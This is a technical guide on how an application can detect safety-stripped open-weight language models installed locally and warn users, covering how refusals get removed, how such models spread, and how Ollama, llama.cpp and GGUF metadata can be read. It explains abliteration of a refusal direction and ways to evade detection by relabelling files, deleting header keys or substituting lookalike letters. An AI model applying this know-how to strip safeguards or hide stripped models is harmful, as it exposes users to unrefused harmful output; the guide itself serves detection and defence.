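# Detecting safety-stripped open-weight models on a user's device and warning the user

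## What a safety-stripped model is and how it reaches a user's device

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, billions of numbers that WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, compares to the knobs and dials of a machine. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, run on their own computer and alter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the advantages of these models: users can host them privately without sending data back to the developer, the only running cost is computing power, and the developer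 cannot later change or withdraw them.

Most major developers also put a model through safety training, which is meant to make it decline harmful requests or handle them with care. A reply in which the model declines is called a refusal. A company that serves a model from its own machines can monitor conversations, screen them with a separate classifier and ban users. These further safeguards depend on controlling access to the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. The safety training remains in the weights, but AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has them.

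A safety-stripped model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed or weakened. Publishers often call such models "uncensored". An application that connects to a model on the user's device, such as a chat window or a writing aid, may need to recognise a safety-stripped model and tell the user. To do that honestly, it has to separate two questions that people often confuse: whether anyone has modified the model since its developer released it, and whether the model refuses harmful requests. A model may refuse reliably even after modification, or refuse almost nothing as its developer released it.

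### How a model fits on a laptop

Many of these models are too large for a home computer at full precision. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights at lower precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, names quantization as the compression method with the widest support on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models. People often quantize somebody else's model and upload the smaller copy.

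Rounding alters most of the numbers in the file, but its purpose is not to change how the model behaves. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, and reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Files for laptops are often rounded more heavily, so this result may not apply to them. Still, a quantized copy of an official release is an altered file, not a stripped model. The official release is its parent model.

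Such copies usually come as GGUF files. Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation page describes the format as a single file that holds a model's metadata and its tensors (the arrays of weights). According to the learning site Curiosity, the file also contains the model's architecture settings, the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, and the chat template that marks whose turn it is to speak. One file is enough to load and run the model. Whoever makes the file also writes its description of the model, and nothing in the format forces that description to match the weights.

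Applications usually send text to a runtime rather than opening the weights themselves. The runtime is the program that loads the model and computes its replies; Ollama and llama.cpp are common examples. Ollama also operates a registry, a public catalogue from which users can download a model with a single command. An application can request the model's declared name and details from the runtime, and it can send the model a prompt and read the reply. With most runtimes, it has no other way to inspect the model unless it can also read the file on disk.

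### How a local model comes to lack refusals

The plainest case involves no removal at all. Developers build a language model in stages, and the first long stage produces a base model, which has learned to continue text and has had neither instruction training nor safety training. It does not refuse because nobody has yet taught it to. Lin and colleagues count such a model among their uncensored ones: Mistral-7B-v0.1, from the French company Mistral AI, which has no moderation mechanisms and had over 19 million downloads. That is the most striking popularity figure in their study, and it belongs to a model that nobody stripped. The count follows from their definition, which covers any model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, whatever its history. (Their paper also uses "base model" to mean parent model, which invites confusion.)

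Fine-tuning is continued training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can adjust all the weights or only a small part of them. Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of data that yield an uncensored model. Toxic datasets contain harmful content and train the model to produce more of it. De-aligned datasets are ordinary question-and-answer collections from which someone has deleted the refusals and moral commentary, so that the model learns to answer everything. Lin and colleagues give the example of Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, whose makers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.1 on three de-aligned datasets. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had no safety training, so the makers prevented the model from learning refusals rather than removing them. A warning that somebody had "removed" this model's safeguards would therefore be wrong about its history, though it might well be right about how the model behaves.

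Abliteration edits a model's weights directly, without retraining. Each layer of the model reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each one depends on a direction in the residual stream. Abliteration alters the matrices that write to the residual stream so that, whatever the input, they add nothing along that direction. If r is the refusal direction and W′ is an altered matrix, then rᵀW′ = 0. The matrix's output at right angles to r is unchanged. The change to each matrix therefore has rank one, with every column a multiple of r.

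The edit is small, and Arditi and colleagues report that it has minimal effect on the model's other capabilities, so a user who judges the model by its summaries and code is unlikely to notice it. It is less certain that one direction captures all of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Mean similarity to a reference direction computed from refusals of harmful requests was 0.70 for other directions of that kind, but only 0.39 for directions computed from refusals of harmless requests. The direction seems to track the contrast between harmful and harmless requests more than refusal in general, so an edit along it may leave some other refusals in place.

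Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. If one of those models lacks refusals, the merged model can lack them too. Merging can also remove safety behaviour when none of the original models was stripped. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the arithmetic used to add safety behaviour to a model can remove it equally well.

A model can also lose its safety training unintentionally. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) studies merging instruction-tuned models with their own base models, a technique for better matching a model's confidence to its accuracy. Its safety tests covered Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B at mixing proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell as the base model's weights were mixed in and levelled off at about the base model's own score, roughly 43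 to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public and the merge is at least as safe. That is a fair point about overall risk, but someone who installs the merge expecting the instruction-tuned model's safety behavior still gets a less safe model.

The last route is weak or patchy safety training by the original developer, of which GLM-5.2 is the best-documented case. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It refused none of the ten multi-step tasks that asked for working exploits without that framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. Nobody had tampered with the weights; CAISI states that it tested no model whose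 built-in safeguards had been removed. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on cyber tasks and found that safeguards hardly interfered. The two institutes also jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback". CAISI needed data-centre hardware to run GLM-5.2, so few people will encounter it on a laptop, but the case shows that confirming a file is an untouched official release does not prove that the model will refuse harmful requests.

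| Why the model lacks refusals | Did anyone modify a released model? | Did it ever have safety training? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a base model | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on data without refusals | Yes | Depends on the parent |
| Abliteration | Yes | Yes |
| Merging | Yes | Usually, in at least one parent |
| Weak original safety training | No | Yes, with gaps |

Only some of these are safety-stripped models as defined above. Base models and releases with gaps in their training are not. When merging accidentally weakens a model's refusals, the result is a modified model, but its publisher may not know the refusals are weaker.

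### From producer to application

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research company 10a Labs, is the most complete account of how stripped models spread. The company looked for the models on Hugging Face and for applications that use them on GitHub, the main public site for program code. The study covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

The study searched Hugging Face for 43 strong keywords and 12 that depend on context, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and crawled everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This turned up 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is one project's page and files). GPT-5 then sorted each candidate into one of five groups in a single pass. It discarded 30% as false positives, which left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed redistributions, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets, or 12,360 repositories in total.

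These figures count repositories, not distinct sets of weights, so one stripped model in five formats can appear several times. No human checked the classifier's work against a known answer, and 10a Labs says it measured neither precision (the share of flagged models that were flagged correctly) nor recall (the share of existing stripped models that it found). The keyword search also favours models whose pages advertise what they are. It could easily miss a stripped model published under a neutral name, which is also a difficult case for a detection tool.

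Lin and colleagues instead started from a small labelled set and followed declared ancestry links between models and datasets, which let them find uncensored models whose own pages don't say they are uncensored. They labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models in their graph as uncensored, and all 84 in a random sample of those proved to be so. The sample is decent evidence that the labels are accurate, but it doesn't show how many uncensored models the method missed. The total is not comparable with 10a Labs' 3,471 originals, because 10a Labs counts models that someone intentionally modified and counts repackaged copies separately, while Lin and colleagues count models that lack safeguards for any reason. For abliterated models alone, WXXI News reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. None of these figures is a complete count, but all run into the thousands,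 and the two sources that track the number over time both show it rising.

The chain starts with producers, who strip the models. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 of them, 61% of whom had published only one model. Before November 2025, producers together released about 89 originals a month. Then a free program named Heretic automated abliteration, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Producers favour models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which make up 41% of the entries and run comfortably on consumer graphics cards and laptops.

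Repackagers then convert a producer's model into GGUF or a similar format, without doing any of the stripping themselves. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of producers also repackage. Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, though one producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 copies. Production is scattered, but three accounts published 52% of all 8,164 copies. The largest takes public requests and has handled roughly 3,000 discussions about them. Another belongs to a student who has made more than 26,000 conversions, mostly of ordinary models and only incidentally of uncensored ones, so a repackager's name is a poor guide to what is in the file.

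Deleting a producer's page does not remove the copies hosted elsewhere. Hugging Face no longer carries one of those three accounts, which had published 936 compressed redistributions, but 10a Labs says downstream copies of them persist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

Safety-stripped models reach applications mostly through registries. 10a Labs collected 44,705 candidate GitHub repositories and kept 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Ollama appears in the descriptions of 43% of these applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. Dolphin, a family of fine-tuned models, is used in 30%, which 10a Labs attributes chiefly to its availability in Ollama's registry, where developers can add it to a program with one command. The timing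 supports the view that developers adopted what was easy to install. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and the acceleration began months before Heretic multiplied the supply of models.

Commercial models also spread through the same channels. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many models, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of the Dolphin model family, and community repackagers then redistributed it 73 times.

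10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or malware. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous, since they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each make up 16%. Someone who installs a program to sort invoices has little reason to wonder whether its model would answer questions about explosives. The Hugging Face repositories were classified in a single unvalidated pass, which is a reason to treat the 25% as rough too, especially since an application's purpose is harder to judge than a file's format.

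### Four situations that a check may face

The model is already on the device by the time a check runs. The user may have searched for it or may never have heard of it, but the weights can be identical in both cases, and nothing in the file shows which is true.

Some users chose the model because it does not refuse. The people WXXI News quotes give various reasons for wanting this. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, says that police may use such a model to simulate attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable to ask. Other users have worse aims, which a notice will not change. All these users already know that the model is uncensored, so they need little more than a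 brief confirmation that the application has recognised it. The notice could perhaps add that the model may encourage users as well as answer them. Hunter describes abliterated models that respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which someone who wanted fewer lectures may not expect. This is one researcher's impression, not a measurement.

Other users do not know that their model's safeguards have been removed. They may have picked a file because it was small enough for their machine, or a relative may have set up the computer. The download page may not have mentioned it, since declared metadata is often incomplete. Lin and colleagues found one model, fine-tuned on a dataset of toxic examples, whose page did not mention whether it had any safeguards. Download counts do not distinguish these users from those who chose such a model deliberately. Unaware users need to know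 at least that the model may carry out harmful requests that the chatbots they are used to would decline, and that this comes from the model and not from a setting they have touched. This information matters most where a child shares the machine, or where someone in distress might turn to the model for advice.

In a third group of cases, an application's developer chose the model. The user installed the application, and it downloaded its default model without offering a choice. 10a Labs' figure of 1,643 applications includes those that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model, so it does not show how often users receive one without knowing. A second, unrelated application may also find the model and offer it in a menu, because Ollama keeps one store of models for the whole computer. The user needs to know that a program chose the model, which program it was if the check can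 tell, and that other models will do the same job. It would be wrong and unfair to suggest that the user went looking for an uncensored model.

Finally, someone may have relabelled a stripped model as an official release. The best-documented case of this technique distributed a password-stealing program rather than a stripped model. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, with a lookalike name and a nearly word-for-word copy of OpenAI's description. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on the site's trending list in under 18 hours, with some 244,000 downloads and 667 likes that were almost certainly inflated. The case shows how easily a stranger can imitate an official release, but not how often anyone does so to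 pass off a model without refusals. The motive for doing that is also less obvious, since publishers of uncensored models usually want people to find them.

A user in this position is wrong about where the model came from, and correcting that should come before any mention of refusals. Someone who trusts the label has no reason to test the model's behaviour, and may already have given customers or pupils access to it. They need to know that the file does not match the release it is labelled as, and that everything else that came with it is therefore suspect. HiddenLayer found a nearly identical malicious loader in six more repositories under another account. One of those had "uncensored" in its name, so people who look for such models are targets as well.

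## Reading what the runtime and the model file declare

Publishers of stripped models usually want people to find their models, so the easiest check is to read the model's name and tags. A metadata probe collects a model's declared name, origin, tags and settings without running any text through the model. The application lists the installed models, requests each model's details from the runtime, reads the header of the model file if it can open it, and, with the user's permission, looks up the parent model's public page. This metadata can show whether the model has been modified only if someone recorded that information, and the probe does not test whether the model refuses any requests.

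### Listing the installed models

To list the models in Ollama, the application sends a request to /api/tags on port 11434 of the user's machine. According to Ollama's *List models*, each entry in the reply contains the model's name, size, last-modified date, digest, format, family, parameter count and quantization level. The interface requires no authentication, so any program on the computer can make the request.

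The name is often the most informative item. A name from Ollama's registry can include the publisher's account before a slash and a variant after a colon, so "somebody/model-uncensored:8b" indicates the publisher, the modification and the size. The digest identifies the model's exact contents, but this helps only if there is a known release to compare it with.

Some entries also contain the fields remote_model and remote_host, which appear when Ollama forwards requests to another machine. The weights are then not on the user's device, so there is no local file to inspect, and what the user types leaves the computer. A probe should record this first, because a notice about "the model on your computer" would be false.

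### What Ollama returns about one model

The application next sends each name to /api/show. Ollama's *Show model details* lists eleven top-level fields in the reply, but the name and the system prompt are not among them, so the application has to take the name from the earlier list. The pkg.go.dev reference for Ollama's Go programming language client library defines a longer reply, with fields for the system prompt, preset messages and the modelfile (the recipe from which Ollama built the model), but it lacks template_source, which the web documentation includes. Neither list is complete, so a probe should look for every field that appears in either.

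A detector should also treat every field as optional. An earlier copy of Ollama's documentation has no `template_source`, `renderer` or `parser` field, and its sample reply gives an exact parameter count that the current sample omits. An old version of Ollama will return a shorter reply, which is no reason for suspicion.

The most useful field for tracing a model's origin is details.parent_model. Glitch9, a third-party toolkit for connecting programs to Ollama, defines it as the parent model if this model is derived from another. In the example in OpenIntegrations' *Get model information*, the parent is "tinyllama:latest" and the system prompt is "You are Mario from Super Mario Bros." The person who made that model may have changed only the prompt. A filled parent field therefore gives the probe another name to examine, but it does not prove that anyone altered the weights.

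An empty parent field proves even less. The field is empty in Ollama's sample reply for Gemma 4, a Google model. Pico AI Homelab's *Models API*, which describes a runtime that imitates Ollama's interface, states that its parent field "for now always returns an empty string". A probe that read an empty field as "no parent" would classify every model on that runtime as an original.

The template field holds the chat template, which can contain standing instructions as well as turn markers. It is worth reading only if Ollama uses it, which the template_source field shows. Some values of that field mean that Ollama formats the prompt with its own code and ignores any template packaged with the model. Others point to a template in Ollama's format or to one inside the GGUF file. The value "none" means that no template is in use, which is equally consistent with a base model, which has not been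 trained to take turns, and a carelessly packaged chat model.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the runtime places before the conversation. A prompt that tells the model never to refuse shows what the packager wanted and may change the model's behaviour, but it does not change the weights, so the model might refuse normally once the user deletes the prompt. Preset messages work similarly. Ollama's *api* (2025) describes them as messages added before chat and generation requests, and a packager could use them to show the model examples of compliance. A probe should keep both for the behaviour test, which should run under the same conditions as the user's own conversations, but it should not report a model as modified because of either one.

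The remaining fields mainly help to identify the family. The license field may contain text such as Google's Gemma terms of use, which suggests that the model derives from Gemma even if its local name is "my-assistant". The capabilities field lists features such as text completion, vision and thinking (working through a problem before answering), which an application needs to decide which buttons to show. None of the values in Ollama's sample concerns refusal.

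The model_info object contains technical metadata, including figures that describe the model's shape. In the Gemma 4 sample, these include 42 blocks, an embedding length of 2,560 and a context length of 131,072. Abliteration changes the values inside some matrices but not their dimensions, and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't change the dimensions either, so a stripped copy will normally have the same figures as its parent. The figures can show that a file labelled as one model has the architecture of another, but they cannot distinguish an official release from an abliterated copy of it.

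The `model_info` field could also include the origin keys from the file's header, such as the full name and tags, but Ollama's sample includes none of them. A probe should look for them there but not rely on them being present.

### llama.cpp and LM Studio

The server that comes with llama.cpp gives less information about a model's origin but more about the file. Debian's *README.md*, a copy of the server's manual, describes a /props request that returns the path to the model file and the chat template. A second request, /v1/models, returns an identifier and some size figures. The identifier is the file path by default, but whoever starts the server can replace it with any alias. The manual's example alias is "gpt-4o-mini", the name of a commercial OpenAI model that isn't available for download. A probe should therefore prefer the path from /props to the identifier from /v1/models. However,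 the path in the manual's sample is relative to the server's folder, so another application may not be able to find the file from it.

The manual describes a list containing a single model. The server can also hold several models and switch between them, which llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation* calls router mode. An application should therefore check which model will answer before reporting on it.

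The llama.cpp server lists the LoRA adapters it has loaded at the path /lora-adapters, which has no counterpart in Ollama's documented replies. A LoRA adapter is a small file of additional weights, often produced by fine-tuning, that the runtime applies on top of a model. Somebody could leave an official release untouched on disk and load an adapter that removes its refusals, and every check of the main file would then pass. The list gives each adapter's path and scale. A scale of zero means the adapter is off, but an individual request can override it, so a probe should treat a loaded adapter as relevant even when its default scale is zero.

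LM Studio is a desktop program that runs local models and offers them to other applications. Its *List your models* documents a single request that returns each model's publisher, unique key, display name, architecture, quantization and an optional description. Because the publisher has its own field, the application doesn't have to extract an account from the model's name. The sample request includes an access token, which an application may have to get from the user.

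| Declared item | Ollama | llama.cpp server | LM Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes, from the list | File path or alias | Yes |
| Publisher | Only as part of the name | No | Yes |
| Parent model | Yes, but may be empty | No | No |
| Chat template | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licence | Yes | No | No |
| Path to the file | No dedicated field | Yes | No |
| Loaded adapters | No dedicated field | Yes | No |

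### The header of a GGUF file

If the application can open the model file, it can read all the metadata stored with the weights, not just the part the runtime reports. Debian's *gguf.md* reproduces the full GGUF specification. A GGUF file begins with the four bytes "GGUF", followed by the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The entries come next, each with a key, a value type and a value. The weights come last, so a program can read the metadata without loading several gigabytes.

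The model's vocabulary makes this a little slower. It is stored in the metadata as a long list of strings, and the format records how many strings a list contains but not how many bytes they occupy. A program reading the file therefore can't skip the list and has to step through every entry, which means 128,256 entries for the Llama 3.1 model in llama.cpp's manual. The program should also reject implausible lengths, because the file comes from an untrusted source and a malformed one could declare a string larger than the computer's memory.

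These are the header keys that matter most to the probe:

| Key | Meaning in the specification | How it can expose a stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| general.name | Human-readable name of the model | May include a term such as "uncensored" |
| general.finetune | What the parent was optimised toward | May read "abliterated" |
| general.tags | Search terms | May list the terms users search for |
| general.base_model entries | Name, author, organisation and addresses of each parent | May name another stripped model |
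| general.quantized_by | Who quantized the model | Identifies the repackager |
| general.repo_url | Address of the model's repository | Leads to a page that may describe the change |

The specification uses "base_model" for any parent model, not just a pretrained one, so the entry may well name a chat model with full safety training. A merged model can list several parents, and general.base_model.count gives their number. Keys beginning with general.source record where a converted file came from. The general.datasets key lists training data, which could reveal fine-tuning on a dataset without refusals.

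None of these keys alone shows that somebody stripped the model. The specification's examples for the fine-tuning field are "Chat" and "Instruct", which describe ordinary official releases. An instruction-tuned release can properly declare the base model it came from. The name under general.quantized_by may belong to a repackager who mostly converts ordinary models. The probe therefore has to examine what the fields contain, not just whether they are present.

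The fields may also be missing, because every key in the table above is optional. A file with no name, publisher or parent is valid, and under the specification, programs should treat an omitted value as unknown. The specification does require general.architecture, general.quantization_version if any weights are quantized, and general.alignment, although programs should assume a value of 32 if general.alignment is absent. That field sets the spacing of data in the file, in bytes, and is unrelated to safety. Each architecture also has some required dimensions, seven in the case of LLaMA.

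The specification has no standard key for whether a model had safety training, whether anyone removed it, or how often the model refuses. Communities may add their own keys under a distinctive prefix, and widely used ones can later become standard, so such a field could appear. Until then, a program can find signs of stripping only in text that publishers chose to put in fields meant for something else.

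An application can also search the filename. The specification's naming convention has up to seven parts: base name, size, fine-tune, version, encoding (the quantization scheme), type and shard (for a model split over several files). Searching the whole filename avoids two problems with reading only the fine-tune part. The specification warns against expecting filenames to parse perfectly, and if the version is missing, a program can easily mistake the encoding for the fine-tune. The fine-tune's name can also end up in the base name. Hermes 2 Pro is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, but in one of the specification's examples, the sample parser puts "Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3" in the base name and leaves the fine-tune part empty.

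### Looking up the parent's page

The header or runtime may list a parent model that is not installed. The parent's public page can supply a fuller name, tags, and a link to its own parent. Following these links, as Lin and colleagues did, can find models that a name search would miss.

The lookup reveals to the hosting site that someone at the user's internet address is interested in that model, and people often run models locally to avoid leaving such traces. The application should therefore ask the user's permission first, and it should work without the lookup if the user declines.

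The application should also check the address, because whoever made the file wrote it. An address under general.base_model could point to a server that logs visitors, or to a device on the user's home network. The application should contact only a short list of known model-hosting sites. It needs to send only the request for the page.

### A rule for reading the fields

A short rule can turn the collected text into an answer:

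```
function check_declared(model, network_allowed):
    to_check = [model]
    seen = []

    while to_check is not empty and length(seen) < 10:
        m = remove the first item from to_check
        if m.id is in seen: continue
        add m.id to seen

        for each text in names_and_tags(m):
            if normalise(text) contains a term in STRIPPING_TERMS:
                return "declared modified", m.id, text

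        for each account in publishers(m):
            if normalise(account) is in STRIPPING_PUBLISHERS:
                return "declared modified", m.id, account

        for each parent in declared_parents(m):
            add look_up(parent, network_allowed) to to_check

    return "unknown"

function normalise(text):
    convert text to Unicode form NFKC, then to lower case
    delete spaces and the characters - _ . / :
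    return text
```

Normalising removes differences that carry no meaning, so that "Un-Censored", "UNCENSORED" and "un_censored" all match one term. NFKC is a standard conversion that, among other things, turns the full-width letters common in East Asian text into ordinary ones. It does not convert Cyrillic letters into the Latin letters they resemble, so a publisher could easily avoid a match by substituting them.

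The list of terms starts with "uncensored" and "abliterated" and has to grow, with equivalents in other languages, as 10a Labs' keyword list did. Only terms that are clear without context belong in this rule. "Heretic", the name of the abliteration program, is doubtful because it could just as well appear in the name of a model for writing fantasy stories. For such words, an application could require a second clue from another field. It should compare very short terms with whole words before deleting the separators, since they might otherwise match by accident across two words.

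The function names_and_tags collects the local name, the filename, any adapter filenames, and the header's name, fine-tune, tags and datasets. It leaves out the licence, template, system prompt and free-form description because a term in these longer texts may not describe the model itself. For example, a system prompt could tell the model not to produce uncensored material, and a description could compare an official model with an abliterated one.

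The publisher list should contain only accounts that publish nothing but stripped models. It should exclude repackagers, so the rule ignores `general.quantized_by`. The list will catch prolific producers but miss most others, since the majority have released only one model. Someone also has to keep it current because accounts change names and disappear.

For each declared parent, look_up returns at least the parent's name. If the parent is also installed, it adds the runtime's details, and if the user has allowed network requests, it adds the fields from the public page. The rule is then applied to the parent in the same way. A merged model gets a positive answer if any of its parents does. The list of models already seen prevents an endless loop when two models are each declared as the other's parent, and the limit of ten, which is arbitrary, keeps a long family tree from delaying the application.

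In this rule, "declared modified" means that the metadata declares a change of the kind that removes refusals, in this model or one of its ancestors. The rule returns "unknown" for a model openly fine-tuned on medical texts, because its metadata contains nothing about refusals. The rule also returns which model matched and the matching text, so a notice can tell the user that the file or its declared parent is labeled as abliterated, instead of claiming that the application discovered a modification. Even a true declaration does not establish how the model behaves, because somebody may have trained refusals back into a descendant of a stripped model.

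### Why the rule never returns "safe"

The rule checks labels, and a missing label is not evidence of safety. A publisher can omit every descriptive key and still produce a valid file. Whoever creates a model in Ollama supplies its name, template, licence and system prompt, and Ollama's library has a function that copies an existing model under another name. Even if missing or false labels were rare, the rule would not justify telling the user that a model is safe.

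Even if every field were complete and accurate, the probe could at best identify an unaltered official release. That release might still be a base model or, like GLM-5.2, have gaps in its safety training. Calling it "safe" would be a claim about its behavior based only on evidence of its origin.

A function that can return "safe" also creates a practical problem, because sooner or later a developer will connect that value to a green tick. Users would then trust a model more because of a check that never examined it, and someone who might have asked a relative or tested the model would see no need. A function with only two possible answers, neither of them "safe", prevents this. An "unknown" result is a reason to run stronger checks, and if there are none, it is still accurate.

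### Three invented examples

All the models, names and people in these examples are invented.

A user runs llama.cpp's server with a file called Alderlight-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v1.0-Q4_K_M.gguf. The application reads the path from /props and extracts the filename. Under the GGUF convention, Alderlight is the base name, 8B the size, "Instruct-abliterated" the fine-tune, v1.0 the version and Q4_K_M the encoding. The rule searches the whole filename without splitting it into these parts. It normalises the name to "alderlight8binstructabliteratedv10q4kmgguf", finds "abliterated" in it, and returns "declared modified" with the filename as its reason. The check doesn't need the file's header or the network. The user very probably knows already that the model is modified, since the word is in the name of the file they chose to run.

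In another household, a father sets up a computer for his daughter. In Ollama, he creates a model called "homework-helper" from one he already uses, "alderlight-uncensored:8b", with a system prompt telling it to be a patient tutor. The list of installed models shows "homework-helper:latest", which matches none of the rule's terms. The reply from /api/show contains no header name or tags, but its details.parent_model field reads "alderlight-uncensored:8b". The rule adds the parent to its queue, finds "uncensored" in the parent's name, and returns "declared modified" with the parent as the reason.

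The father wanted a name that his daughter would recognise and probably didn't mean to hide anything, but the new name hides the model's origin from the person who most needs to know it. The application can truthfully report that "homework-helper" comes from a model whose name describes it as uncensored, but not whether the tutor prompt has made the model more careful, because the probe has not sent the model any requests.

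In the last case, someone takes the Alderlight file from the first example, deletes the optional keys from its header and saves it as assistant.gguf, without changing the weights. Another user downloads the file and adds it to Ollama as "assistant". The parent field is empty, and model_info gives only the architecture, the quantization version and the usual dimensions, all of which match the official Alderlight release. The rule returns "unknown" because there is no publisher or parent model to look up.

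The application would give the same answer for the official Alderlight release if somebody had saved it with an equally bare header. It should not hint that the second user's model is suspicious, because many harmless files will produce this result. But the first user got "declared modified" for the same weights, and the two files differ only in a few lines of text that anyone can delete.

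## How far declared metadata can be trusted

A metadata field can be empty, ambiguous, lost when the model is copied, or false. The first three problems usually leave an application with no answer, or with a false alarm that a second check can correct, but a false field can lead it to a confident wrong answer.

### Empty fields

Most empty metadata fields are empty because the publisher didn't fill them in. Hugging Face lets an uploader name a model's parent in a field called base_model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a report on a tool that traces a model's ancestry from its weights, describe this field as optional and unverified. They cite an earlier count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models efficiently, reports that 74.2% of all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026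 had no lineage information. Among the most downloaded fifth, the figure was 54.3%.

Those figures somewhat overstate how often uploaders neglect to declare a parent model. Models trained from scratch have no parent, and the count includes every kind of model on the site, not just language models.

Metadata that names a model's parent doesn't necessarily show how the parent was modified. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models from January 2025 and found that over half of the entries for licence and reuse method (how a model was derived, such as by quantization, merging or fine-tuning) were empty. Without the reuse method, a reader can't tell whether a child model is just a compressed copy or a version retrained to answer everything. The researchers then trained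 classifiers to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags. This raised the number of derivation chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning became the most common pattern. Although the added entries are predictions, they suggest that publishers often don't declare fine-tuning, which is one of the main ways to remove refusals.

Safety information is even scarcer. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an automated documentation tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found a safety-risk assessment for 9.76% and technical limitations for 16.74%. Some of the gaps probably come from the tool itself. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is hard to believe of so many publishers, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that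 its extraction logic may affect the results. Although 99.99% of the records had a description, only 211 of those descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text, so a detector should treat a placeholder as an empty field.

The parent's name may still appear in the text of the model card, the page that describes the model. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, tested how well cards reveal a model's parent, using HuggingBench, a collection of Hugging Face data that includes a parent-identification task. Simply reading the card did nearly as well as the best method that used a graph of related models. The task needs models whose parents somebody has recorded, so their publishers may be more careful than most. Still, an application with permission to fetch the page should look for a parent's name in the text as well as in the field. A card may also name a model only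 for comparison, so the application should investigate a name found in the text before treating it as the parent.

The metadata of stripped models also has gaps, even when publishers advertise the models. 10a Labs found no metadata indicating which technique was used for 21% of its 3,471 originals, or about 730 models. For another 17%, it could identify abliteration but not the program that performed it. An application can truthfully report that the page for one of those 730 models describes it as uncensored, but not that somebody edited its weights.

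Lin and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they determined a development method for 98% of their uncensored models. However, they count compression as a development method, and 8,647 of their 11,598 models were compressed copies. Knowing how a repackager compressed a model doesn't reveal how someone else had removed its refusals.

### Ambiguous words

Sometimes a publisher uses a word in good faith, but a program matches it without its context and returns a positive result that a person reading the whole sentence would reject.

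10a Labs found that 30.3% of its candidate repositories, about 5,370, were false positives. This figure is not the error rate for the word "uncensored" in a model's name, because some of the search terms needed context. The pool also included the whole output of 15 prolific producers, so some of their ordinary models may have been included without matching any search term.

In a more direct test, Lin and colleagues searched the full metadata of 2,436 labelled models, half of them uncensored, for terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "lewd". The search classified 74.18% of the models correctly. The reported recall is also 74.18%, so the figures are probably averages over the two equal classes. If so, the reported average precision of 82.60% implies that the search classified nearly all of one class correctly but only about half of the other. At least 866 of the 1,218 uncensored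 models carried an "Uncensored" tag, so the search must have caught nearly every uncensored model and wrongly flagged about half of the censored ones.

An official model card can easily contain "NSFW" in a passage about what the developer filtered out of the training data. The rule in the previous section avoids such false matches by excluding long descriptions from the search.

### Information lost in copying

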